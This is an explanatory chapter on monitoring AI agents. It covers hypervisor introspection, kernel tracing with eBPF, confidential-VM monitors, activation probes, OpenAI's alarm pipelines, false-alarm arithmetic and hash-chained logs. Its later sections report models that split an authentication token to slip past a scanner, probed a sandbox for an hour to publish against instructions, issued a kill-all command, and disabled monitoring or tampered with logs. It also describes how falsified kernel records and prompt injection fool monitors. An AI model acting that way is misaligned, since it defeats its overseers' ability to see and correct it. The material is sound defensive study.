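A guest's memory appears to the hypervisor as numbered pages, with no indication of what each contains. To list the processes running during the package installation described earlier, an observer can follow the guest kernel's process records, each of which contains the address of the next. The observer needs to know where the first record is and how a record is laid out. The debugging information that accompanies the kernel provides both.

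The numbers in this example are invented, and its pages hold 1,000 bytes instead of the usual 4,096 to keep the arithmetic simple:

1. The debugging information gives the first record's virtual address as 5,040, which is position 40 on page 5.
2. A processor register called CR3 gives the location of the guest's page table. The observer looks up page 5 there and finds guest physical page 2, so the address becomes 2,040.
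3. The hypervisor's own table maps guest page 2 to page 9 of the real memory. The observer reads the bytes at 9,040.
4. In this kernel's layout, a record starts with the address of the next record, followed by the process number and the name. The bytes decode to 7,200, 1 and "init".
5. The observer translates 7,200 in the same way and finds 5,600, 212 and "python3". At 5,600 it finds 5,040, 213 and "pip". That last address leads back to the first record, so the list is complete.

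Real Linux records are much larger, but the procedure is similar. For their prototype, Livewire, Garfinkel and Rosenblum adapted an existing tool for examining the memory of crashed Linux kernels instead of writing all the code themselves. Livewire could then find, for example, which processes held a type of network socket that intruders often use. Most of its periodic checks took fewer than 50 lines of Python.

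### The semantic gap and a lying kernel

The semantic gap is the difference between the raw bytes at 9,600, where the last record sits in real memory, and the statement that `pip` is running. The observer needs knowledge of the guest kernel to interpret those bytes, and that knowledge can go out of date. If a new kernel version stored the name eight bytes later, the same procedure would return nonsense. Bushouse (2018), in *Cloud-ready Hypervisor-based Security*, found that his tool worked on two Linux kernels released about a year apart because the structures it read had not changed, though other structures may be less stable.

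An intruder who controls the guest kernel can also exploit the gap. Suppose the intruder changes the address in the `python3` record from 5,600 to 5,040. The hypervisor still reads every byte correctly, but the observer now returns to the start of the list after two records and wrongly reports that `pip` is not running. The `pip` record is still in memory, and the kernel can still run `pip` because Linux chooses what to run next from separate scheduling structures.

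Bushouse, following earlier researchers, distinguishes a soft semantic gap from a strong one. The soft gap arises in interpreting the memory of an uncompromised kernel, and he regards it as a solved engineering problem. The strong gap arises when an attacker may have arranged the memory to mislead the observer, and it remains unsolved.

Livewire had partial defences. Its "lie detector" fetched a list of processes from the guest through an ordinary remote login and compared it with the list from memory. This exposes an intruder who has tampered with the guest's listing program, but not one who has altered a structure that both lists depend on. Livewire also searched all of the guest's memory for known malicious code, which doesn't require an accurate process list. It marked the kernel's code as read-only from the hypervisor and halted the guest if anything tried to change it. Process records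 can't have the same protection because the kernel legitimately changes them constantly.

Reading memory that an attacker may control also puts the monitor at risk, since a malformed record could trigger a bug in the monitor's code. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore kept the monitor in a separate process, so that an attacker who took it over would not automatically control the hypervisor.

### Goalkeeper and Arav

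Reading memory at intervals misses any process that starts and finishes between two readings. Bushouse built two systems that instead interrupt the guest at chosen moments.

Goalkeeper makes the processor trap whenever the guest writes to CR3, which a guest kernel must do to switch between ordinary processes. Bushouse knew of no way for a guest to hide a running process from the trap. At each switch, Goalkeeper checks whether the process is new or its memory layout has changed. In 88% of cases neither was true, and the guest resumed after about 16 microseconds. In the rest, Goalkeeper read details such as the process's name, owner, parent, arguments and libraries, and compared them with a rule for that program.

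If a process breaks its rule, Goalkeeper writes into the guest kernel's memory so that the kernel sends the process a signal to quit. If the process ignores that signal, Goalkeeper sends one it cannot ignore. As a last resort, Goalkeeper crashes the process by overwriting its stack, the memory that holds its current working data.

Bushouse tested Goalkeeper on 100 Linux desktops running on one server. It slowed the desktops by 3.1% and used about 5 MB of memory for each. It stopped unauthorised processes after they had used an average of 8.6 milliseconds of processor time, and stopped no processes by mistake. The desktops ran a fixed set of software, for which a script had generated 7,270 rules in advance, one per program.

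An agent's sandbox is less predictable, because the agent may write a new program every few minutes, with no rule to compare it to. The agent may also run its code in an interpreter such as Python, whose program file is the same whatever script it runs. Bushouse lists interpreted programs among the cases where Goalkeeper has difficulty detecting malicious activity. Goalkeeper can also miss changes within a single turn on the processor, which may last tens of milliseconds.

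Arav sets breakpoints by replacing instructions in the guest's memory with ones that trap to the hypervisor. When the guest reaches a breakpoint, Arav records the event, restores the original instruction, lets the guest execute it, and puts the breakpoint back. Bushouse used 20 to 30 breakpoints to monitor two virtual routers, which are unsuited to ordinary monitoring software, and measured less than 0.6% overhead. The overhead is low because Arav interrupts only a few chosen functions. An operator could watch particular functions in an agent's software in the same way, but someone would have to locate those functions again after each update.

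Existing monitoring software can also move to the hypervisor. *Hyperagents* (2018) reports that GRR, a tool for investigating running machines, kept 89% of its code after the move and used 40% less memory than separate copies in each guest virtual machine. But Bushouse wrote that hypervisor-based security was still not routine in production after fifteen years of research. He blamed poor scaling, a lack of high-level tools, and cloud services that gave customers no way to inspect their own virtual machines.

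### Other vantage points

Introspection is one of several ways to watch a workload from outside. The others usually need less knowledge of the guest but leave out more.

| Vantage point | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System calls in the host kernel | Programs started, files opened and connections made by a container | Activity behind a guest kernel; pure computation |
| Virtual disk | Blocks read and written; files, if the observer can interpret the file system | Reads that the guest answers from memory; contents of encrypted files; which process made the request |
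| Network flows | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Contents of encrypted connections; the program responsible; traffic inside the machine |
| Processor counters | Instructions executed, memory delays, how busy the processor is | What the program is computing, and for whom |
| GPU counters | Use of computing units and memory, power, temperature | Which model is running, on what data and for what purpose |

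How useful system calls are for monitoring depends on the sandbox. If the workload runs in a container, the host kernel can record the name of every file it opens. With a microVM, file names stay inside the guest, so to get them an operator must trace calls inside the guest, use introspection, or interpret the disk's contents.

#### Encrypted traffic

Most network connections now use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts data between the two programs at either end. A network observer can usually still see when an agent sent data, how much it sent and to which address. Sending two gigabytes would be suspicious if the agent's task was to correct a spelling mistake. But a password sent to a code-hosting site that the agent uses all day would not stand out, because the observer would see only a few kilobytes of encrypted data.

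An operator can read encrypted traffic by routing it through a proxy that decrypts each connection and opens a new one to the destination. The sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. The operator can also read the data inside the machine, just before the encryption library encrypts it or just after the library decrypts a reply. This needs no proxy, but it misses programs that use a different library unless the operator adds a probe for that library too. If a script itself encrypts a file before sending it over an ordinary connection, both methods capture only the encrypted file.

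#### Computation inside a GPU

When a guest controls a GPU directly, its commands don't trap to the hypervisor. Introspection can still read the guest's main memory, including data waiting to go to the GPU or just returned from it. But a model's weights and intermediate results are mostly in the GPU's own memory, and their layout depends on the program that put them there. The semantic gap is therefore wider than for an ordinary Linux process, which the kernel records in a documented structure.

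GPU counters help with coarser questions. Sustained high power use and full memory suggest that a supposedly idle machine is running a large job, but training one model can produce readings much like those from heavy use of another. An intruder who controls the guest can also falsify readings that come from a driver inside it. Power measurements from the server's management controller don't depend on that driver, though they are less detailed.

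These limits matter most for agents that write their own GPU programs. On an ordinary inference server, the operator's software can record the model's text and internal activity directly.

### Tracing AI agents through the kernel

Recent tools for monitoring agents mostly use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and run them whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks that each program will finish and only access memory it is allowed to use. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares eBPF with ptrace, Linux's older debugging interface. Monitoring with eBPF can add much less overhead because it runs inside the kernel, which avoids constant switching between the kernel and a separate monitoring program.

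#### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two sets of eBPF probes to monitor an agent. One attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's prompts and the model's responses in unencrypted form. The other records when the agent or any of its child processes starts a program, opens a file or makes a connection.

AgentSight then links the two streams by checking whether a process descends from the agent, whether an action follows a response within 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, command or address in the response also appears in a system call. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

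In one test, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%. The tests show that the method can work, but a few case studies aren't enough to estimate how many attacks it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise.

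#### Following actions through files

AgentSight can fail to link an agent's action to its effects if they happen later. Suppose an agent adds an entry to `cron`, the Linux job scheduler, that runs a script an hour later. `cron` starts the script, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, addressed this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model:

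1. When AgentLoupe detects a new prompt, it gives the agent's process a numbered label.
2. Any process that the agent starts inherits the label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe records the label against that file.
4. When another process opens or runs the file, it receives the label too, even days later.

In a test of the `cron` attack, AgentLoupe traced the script's later network connection back to the original request. In another test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file that a later session read and followed, and AgentLoupe linked the two sessions. It gives each new prompt a new label and records its link to the old one, which helps keep unrelated work from merging into one chain.

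Labelling makes tasks take up to 8% longer. Bao and colleagues also measured AgentSight on their own three tasks and found overheads of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little here, since AgentLoupe with labelling switched off appeared to make one task 0.1% faster, which is presumably noise. The researchers have not yet measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. They argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss the delayed attacks, but they have not yet compared the two systems directly.

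*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks processes and files with similar rules but does not read prompts or try to infer intent. It also links a process to its parent when the process exits, so an agent can't break the trail by using a short-lived helper. This rule deliberately includes some links where no data moved. The system added 0.2% to 3.5% to running times. It covers only processes and regular files, so an operator needs another tool for network connections.

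#### Where the tracer has to run

These tools share a kernel with the programs they watch, so Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent has not gained kernel privileges. An agent with those privileges can remove the probes or alter their records. Containers use the host's kernel, so an attacker who took it over would already have escaped the sandbox. In a microVM, the tools and the programs share the guest's kernel, and the operator assumes the guest may be hostile.

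Tracing and introspection can make up for each other's weaknesses. A tracer inside the guest records file names and commands with little overhead, while the hypervisor checks that nobody has changed the guest kernel's code. The operator should send the tracer's records out of the guest promptly, since an intruder there can't alter records that have already left.

What a tracer can record also depends on where the agent's harness runs. AgentSight and AgentLoupe are designed for setups where the prompts and the resulting actions pass through the same machine. In Anthropic's design, the harness runs outside the sandbox, so a tracer in the sandbox records commands without the conversation that produced them. The operator then has to match the commands to the conversation using details such as each command's time and text.

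### When encryption shuts the operator out

Confidential virtual machines block introspection at the third step of the earlier example. The hypervisor can find page 9 of the real memory, but its contents are encrypted. The processor also protects the guest's saved registers, including CR3, so the hypervisor can't find the guest's page table.

A customer who owns a confidential virtual machine may still want to inspect it, because encryption doesn't stop an attacker from breaking in through a flaw in the customer's own software. An ordinary monitoring program inside the machine can read its memory, but an intruder who takes over the guest kernel can disable the program. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to protect a monitor inside the machine.

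*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) uses a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP processors that divides a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. Its monitoring agent, a small program with no AI in it, runs at the highest level and can read all of the machine's memory. The operating system runs at a lower level and can't read or change the agent, even if an intruder controls the kernel.

To inspect the machine, its owner connects to the agent over an encrypted channel and uses attestation to verify that the right software is running. The hypervisor carries the messages on this channel but can't read them. The agent can read memory and registers, report when something accesses a chosen page, and request that the hypervisor pause the operating system so that memory doesn't change during the inspection. Schwarz and Rossow also adapted a common introspection library so existing analysis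 tools can use the agent.

The cloud provider can still prevent an inspection, because its hypervisor controls when the agent gets processor time. Schwarz and Rossow's guarantees don't cover this denial of service, or a provider that cooperates with the intruder. Like Livewire, their agent also has to interpret kernel memory that may have been falsified.

In *Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents*, Nono and Kourai (2025) split monitoring between two confidential virtual machines. A small agent in the monitored machine sends pages of memory to a full intrusion detector in the other. The two machines' memories have different encryption keys, so the agent and the detector encrypt their messages with a separate key they share.

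Nono and Kourai offer two ways to protect the agent. The operator can confine the workload to a container and put the agent in the kernel outside it. This barely slows the workload, but an intruder who takes over the kernel can disable the agent. Alternatively, the operator can run the workload in a second virtual machine inside the first, with the agent in the hypervisor between them. This isolates the agent better but slows input and output. The agent also takes longer to read memory because it has to translate addresses from outside the inner machine.

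Both designs let the virtual machine's owner watch the workload, provided the owner installs the agent before the workload starts. A company that rents servers for its AI system could use either design to monitor the system while hiding its data from the cloud provider. The provider could still see only outside signals such as network traffic and power use.

### The same file read, for different reasons

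Some system-level events need little interpretation, unlike most of what an agent does. For example, a package installer has no legitimate reason to rewrite the kernel's code, and Livewire halted the guest if anything tried to.

The kernel records the same system calls whether an agent reads a file to do its task or to steal what is in it. For example, developers often keep passwords in a file called `.env`. Reading it is diligent work if the user asked why a program can't connect to its database, but may be the start of a theft if the user asked for a spelling correction. Bao and colleagues make this point about the scheduler's configuration file, where whether a change is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it.

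Adding the user's request to the record, as AgentSight and AgentLoupe do, helps with the spelling correction. It helps less with the database problem, because the agent had a good reason to read the passwords and could still misuse them afterwards. A tracer could follow the agent's process from `.env` to its next upload of code, but it labels whole processes and files, not individual pieces of data. An agent that uploaded only the connection fix would therefore leave the same trail as one that hid a password in the upload.

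## Watching the model's text and internal activity, and deciding when to raise an alarm

A tracer in the tool sandbox can record that an agent opened the `.env` file, but not why. The model may have written the reason a few seconds earlier on the inference server, a separate machine whose operator can read the model's text. It might have written that the database connection was failing and it should check the password, or that it should copy the password somewhere else. A hypervisor under the sandbox can observe only what the resulting command does.

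### What the inference server reveals

An agent's session reaches the inference server as text. The prompt contains the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier tool calls, so a monitor can compare each new action with what the user asked for. The model then writes its chain of thought, the reasoning that recent models produce before they answer or act, followed by a tool call or a reply. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the network computes long lists of numbers called activations.

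*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists prompts, actions, final outputs and activations as the usual evidence for a program that looks for misbehaviour. If a model is trained to reason in ordinary language, the program can also use its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published before the company released its GPT-6 models, reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

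### Reading activations with a probe

People can't read activations directly, so operators train a small classifier, called a probe, to interpret them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers ran prompts labelled harmful or harmless through Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, and saved the activations from a layer in the middle of the network. They then adjusted each probe until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible.

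The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activations by a list of learned weights and averages the results:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n,

where w is the list of weights, xⱼ is the list of activations for token j, and n is the number of tokens. The probe adds a constant, converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and raises a flag if that number exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator.

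Probes add little computation because they read activations that the model has to compute anyway. Having a second, equally capable model read everything could double the cost of a service. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested performed about as well as classifiers based on full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

But averaging works badly on long texts. For illustration, suppose the ten tokens of a request for an attack score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probe flags the request, but in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses it. One of the improved probes instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result, which would be 5 in both cases. However, a long text has more harmless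 passages that might score highly by chance, so an operator also has to test such a probe on long, harmless documents.

The researchers also combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system let a prompt through if the probe's score was very low, flagged it if the score was very high, and sent the uncertain cases in between to the language model. One cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. The researchers also report a cascade that did better than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost.

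Google's probes are designed to detect malicious users, and the study tested them only on prompts. Detecting an agent that misbehaves on its own is probably harder. Engineers can write thousands of sample requests for cyberattacks to train a probe, but they have few real examples of a model working against its operator, and staged examples may produce different activations from real ones. Even against malicious users, the new probes did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

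### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a programme for monitoring the coding agents that its own staff use. It covered 99.9% of their traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was then the company's most powerful model and read everything the agent had read, written and done, including its chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Among other things, the monitor found agents that tried to get around restrictions, but OpenAI said it had not detected any scheming or sabotage.

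The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and some that nobody had reported. This is encouraging, but it is a fairly weak test because it can't count behaviour that both the monitor and the employees missed.

Critics also objected that a model working against its developer might not report another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged the concern but said that most of the misbehaviour OpenAI found came from models trying too hard to finish the task. He added that OpenAI also ran other monitors, including older models, on the full record of every agent's run.

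OpenAI expanded its monitoring that summer. Until then it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on the training runs it considered riskiest, and had left out some other work in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes the new system:

1. Activation classifiers, which detect signs of trouble in the model's internal activity, run on every token the model produces.
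2. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each more sophisticated and more expensive to run than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing concerning activity.
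4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The first 30 minutes start when the monitoring system surfaces the activity, which may be later than when the agent acted. Even if staff meet both targets, the agent could keep running for an hour after the system surfaces its activity. The rule for step 4 favours caution, since staff don't have to prove that an agent is dangerous before they pause it. But a false alarm they can't resolve in time will interrupt legitimate work.

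OpenAI requires the system for models at least as capable as its Sol model, during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success) and all evaluations that involve tools. On August 7, OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Much of this monitoring therefore covers models being trained or tested rather than agents doing ordinary work.

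OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers, though the proportion varies widely between workloads. If investigating a trajectory took as much computing as producing it, and the activation classifiers used almost none, that would be enough to fully investigate one trajectory in five. The overhead and the two time targets are OpenAI's own figures, and it did not publish with them how often it meets the targets or how many of the alarms are false.

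### Why rare events produce so many false alarms

An operator needs to know its monitor's false-alarm rate because dangerous behaviour is rare. In another invented example, an operator has 10 million trajectories, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor is good by most standards, detecting 95% of dangerous trajectories and wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones.

On average, the monitor flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 dangerous trajectories and 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000, harmless ones, so about one alarm in 1,050 is real. If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to check, the operator needs nearly 1,700 hours of work to find nine or ten dangerous trajectories. Reviewers who have dismissed a thousand false alarms in a row may also not look closely at the next one.

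Adding a second stage is usually a better way to reduce false alarms than raising the threshold, which makes the monitor miss more of the dangerous trajectories. Suppose a more expensive monitor examines only the flagged trajectories, detects 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. This leaves 9.5 × 0.9, or about 8.6, true alarms and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false ones. A person then has fewer than 20 alarms to check, and almost half are true.

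This calculation assumes that the two monitors err independently. The harmless trajectories that reach the second stage aren't a random sample, because the first monitor has already mistaken each of them for a dangerous one. Many might be legitimate security tests, for example, that closely resemble attacks. A second monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary trajectories may do much worse on these:

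| Share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage also flags | False alarms left | True alarms left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 8.6 | about 1 in 2 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.6 | about 1 in 118 |
| 100% (the same errors) | 10,000 | 8.6 | about 1 in 1,170 |

If both monitors wrongly flag the same harmless trajectories, the second stage removes no false alarms and still misses one of the dangerous trajectories that the first stage found.

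Monitors are more likely to err independently if they use different evidence. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that combining a probe with a language model improved performance even when the language model did worse on its own, which suggests that the two make different types of errors. According to the study, a false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time if another monitor checks it before anyone interrupts the user. OpenAI's August design has the same advantages, since its first stage uses activations and its later stages use mainly text and actions. The stages' errors still aren't fully independent, because a legitimate security test may look like an attack in both kinds of evidence.

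Overlap between the two stages' errors matters less for detection in this example. With rates of 95% and 90%, the stages together would catch between 8.5 and 9 of the 10 dangerous trajectories on average, whatever the overlap. It matters more whether those rates hold for real dangerous trajectories. An operator usually measures them on staged examples, and both rates could be lower if the model behaves differently from those examples.

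Real cases are too few to settle the question. Suppose an operator somehow learned of ten dangerous trajectories and its monitor had caught them all. A monitor that detects only 74% of them would still catch all ten about one time in twenty, so the perfect record would be consistent with a detection rate far below 95%.

### Judging a whole trajectory

The example counts trajectories, but many older controls check one action at a time, such as a filter that blocks a forbidden command or a prompt that asks the user to approve a sensitive one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why such checks were not enough for a model the company designed to work for very long periods. The evidence comes from limited internal use, including some evaluations, in the months before July 2026.

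In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that evaluated them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner, which checked for a complete token, did not find one. A monitor reading the whole trajectory would have seen the blocked attempt, the fragments and their reassembly. The model had also written, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

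In another case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. The public project's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one, and published its results on GitHub. Submitting code to GitHub is normal in programming, so a monitor that checked only that action might well have approved it. A monitor needs to see the original instruction, and preferably the hour of failed attempts, to recognise the problem. That hour is also about as long as the two 30-minute targets in OpenAI's August system combined.

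For long runs, there is also a statistical reason to judge the whole. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 1,000 actions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An operator who stopped the agent at every flag would needlessly interrupt most long runs. A monitor that evaluates each flagged action in context can dismiss some of these false alarms, and can also connect mildly suspicious steps that would not individually justify an alarm.

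Reading the whole trajectory can take a lot of computation. A monitor that reread it from the beginning after each of 1,000 actions would read 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 actions. The operator can reduce this work by reusing earlier computations, running the monitor at intervals, or giving it a summary of the earlier steps. But longer intervals delay the alarm, and a summary may leave out a detail that matters later.

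OpenAI suspended internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the model's trajectory as it develops and can pause the session for the user to review. It also found that the model was worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained it to remember them better. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and that the ones they missed were all low-severity.

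The report gives no detection rate, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the reruns. The report's judgements of severity are also open to question, because one of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. OpenAI restored limited access after the test and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends partly on the same monitor noticing any circumvention.

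### When the written reasoning is incomplete

The model that split the token was easy to understand because it wrote out what it was doing, which other models may not do. *Monitoring Monitorability* notes that a chain of thought does not represent all of a model's computation, so it may not faithfully reflect the reasoning behind an action. A model could open `.env` for one reason and write down another, or write down nothing relevant, without deliberately deceiving anyone.

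Training can make a model's reasoning a less reliable guide to its plans. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden plan, the model may learn to stop mentioning such plans instead of abandoning them. Developers therefore try to keep the reasoning away from the programs that assign rewards. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that they accidentally exposed reasoning to these programs during part of their training, though OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor.

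How well people can monitor a model also depends on the network's design. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared a trend towards architectures whose reasoning people could not read at all.

Because of these limits, a low number of flags is hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour would explain the drop, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, so some of the difference might come from misbehaviour the monitor missed. This doubt applies less to tests that count a model's actions. In one, OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets around very difficult hacking tasks. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of tests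 and Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Activation probes don't depend on a model writing down its plans, so they are a useful addition to a text monitor. But a probe detects patterns similar to those in its labelled training examples, so it may miss a kind of plan that nobody has recognised yet. An operator also has to retrain its probes for each new model, because different networks represent the same idea with different activation values.

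### Customers' data

A monitor that reads whole conversations also reads any private material people include, such as contracts, source code and medical records. The operator can limit this intrusion by letting automated monitors read everything and showing a conversation to a person only after an alarm. The operator still has to keep each conversation long enough for someone to investigate, and some customers don't want their data kept at all.

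OpenAI offers eligible business customers "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and excludes them from the logs it uses to monitor for abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only over several interactions, while the existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. If a customer's program resends the whole conversation with every request, a check of the latest request can still cover the earlier steps, but it cannot connect that conversation with one from the day before.

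In the summer of 2026, Anthropic required business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Anthropic later softened this rule and planned to let companies hold the data themselves, on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. That same summer, OpenAI instead began testing Private Safety Processing, which is meant to identify patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning. This could reconcile monitoring with privacy, but a narrow warning gives an investigator less information for deciding whether an alarm is false.

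### What a business customer learns from an alarm

Many companies use a model only through an API, an interface that lets their programs send requests to the developer's servers. These companies can check what the agent did on their own machines, but they can't run a probe on the model, so they depend on the developer to tell them about any alarm.

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains how this works for developers. The company monitors requests made through its Responses API, but it can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer uses one of three features that identify a request as part of an earlier conversation. Otherwise, it can send an alert while the agent continues. This monitoring does not cover OpenAI's other interface, Chat Completions,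 although other safety checks apply there.

This leaves out fewer agents than it might seem to, because OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that Astra can call tools only through the Responses API. But a customer could write a harness that extracts commands from Astra's text replies in Chat Completions, and this system would not monitor the resulting agent.

The checks run asynchronously, so the model continues without waiting for the result. A harmful action may therefore be complete before the alarm is raised, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI also warns that false alarms may interrupt legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or the Codex coding agent may be able to review the findings and continue, but a task run through the API can't resume once stopped.

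An API customer learns fairly little from the alert. The first message contains only an identification number, which the customer's program uses to fetch the details. These may include a general category of concern, but they don't include a transcript or full report of the investigation. For a customer with zero data retention, even the category may be missing. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises people in this position to review the work the agent has already done.

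The `request_paused` field indicates that OpenAI has registered a block, but does not confirm that the agent has stopped. For example, the customer's harness might still be carrying out an earlier command. OpenAI tells customers to stop sending further actions, preserve their tool-call records, and ask the person responsible for the task to compare what the agent did with what they intended. It also warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history, so customers who want to reconstruct a run must keep their own records.

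## Keeping logs that the system cannot alter

To reconstruct an agent's run after an alert, a customer needs records that the agent could not have changed. If the agent can edit the log, a clean log may only mean that the agent removed the evidence. *Airlock* notes that audits after recent incidents found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal their actions.

### What to record, and who should write it

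An investigator needs to know what acted, what it asked for, whether the rules allowed it, and what happened. For one connection during the package installation described earlier, a useful record might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 14:02:07, record 318 |
| What acted | Agent session 4417, in sandbox 12 |
| Policy | Network policy, version 9 |
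| Credential | Package-index token 7 |
| Request | Connect to the package index |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 3 |
| Result | Connected; received 11 MB |

The policy field should identify the version of the rules in force when the request was made. If the operator removes the package index from the permitted list on Tuesday, Monday's connection to it will otherwise look like a proxy failure. The credential field should contain a label instead of the token itself, so that people who can read the log cannot use the token. The result needs its own field because a permitted request can still fail.

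The workload can write some of these records itself. A shell keeps a history of commands, for example, and an agent may keep notes on its progress. These logs can include details that no other record has, such as the agent's stated reason for a command, but a compromised program can omit entries or write false ones.

A log kept by whatever served the request is better evidence than the agent's own notes. The network proxy, for example, receives a request for each connection it opens for the sandbox, so it can record them all. Comparing the two kinds of log also shows an investigator where to start if, for instance, the agent's notes list two uploads and the proxy recorded three.

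Even the proxy or file server may have to rely on the workload for some log fields. In Airlock, the guest kernel supplies the user and process numbers that come with each file request, so an intruder who controls that kernel could attribute a read to the wrong process. The record would still correctly show which virtual machine made the request.

### A chain of three records

Keeping the log outside the workload prevents the workload from editing it directly. But the workload might later break into the log's storage or steal an administrator's password. A hash chain makes any resulting changes to the log detectable.

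A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a number of fixed length, and almost any change to the data changes the number. In a hash chain, each record's hash depends on the record and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where rᵢ is record i and hᵢ is its hash.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a number represents each record's contents, that H(h, r) is the last three digits of 31h + 17r, and that the chain starts from h₀ = 1. An agent installs a package, reads the `.env` file of passwords, and connects to a code-hosting site:

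| Record | Contents | r | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Installed `pandas` | 20 | 1 | 371 |
| 2 | Read `.env` | 45 | 371 | 266 |
| 3 | Connected to code-hosting site | 30 | 266 | 756 |

For record 2, for example, 31 × 371 + 17 × 45 = 12,266, which gives 266.

An intruder now changes record 2 to "Read `README`", whose number is 10. Anyone checking the log computes 31 × 371 + 17 × 10 = 11,671, which gives a hash of 671. The stored hash is still 266, so record 2 fails the check.

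The intruder could also replace the stored 266 in record 2 with 671. Record 2 then passes the check, but record 3 still stores 266 as the previous hash, so the check fails at record 3.

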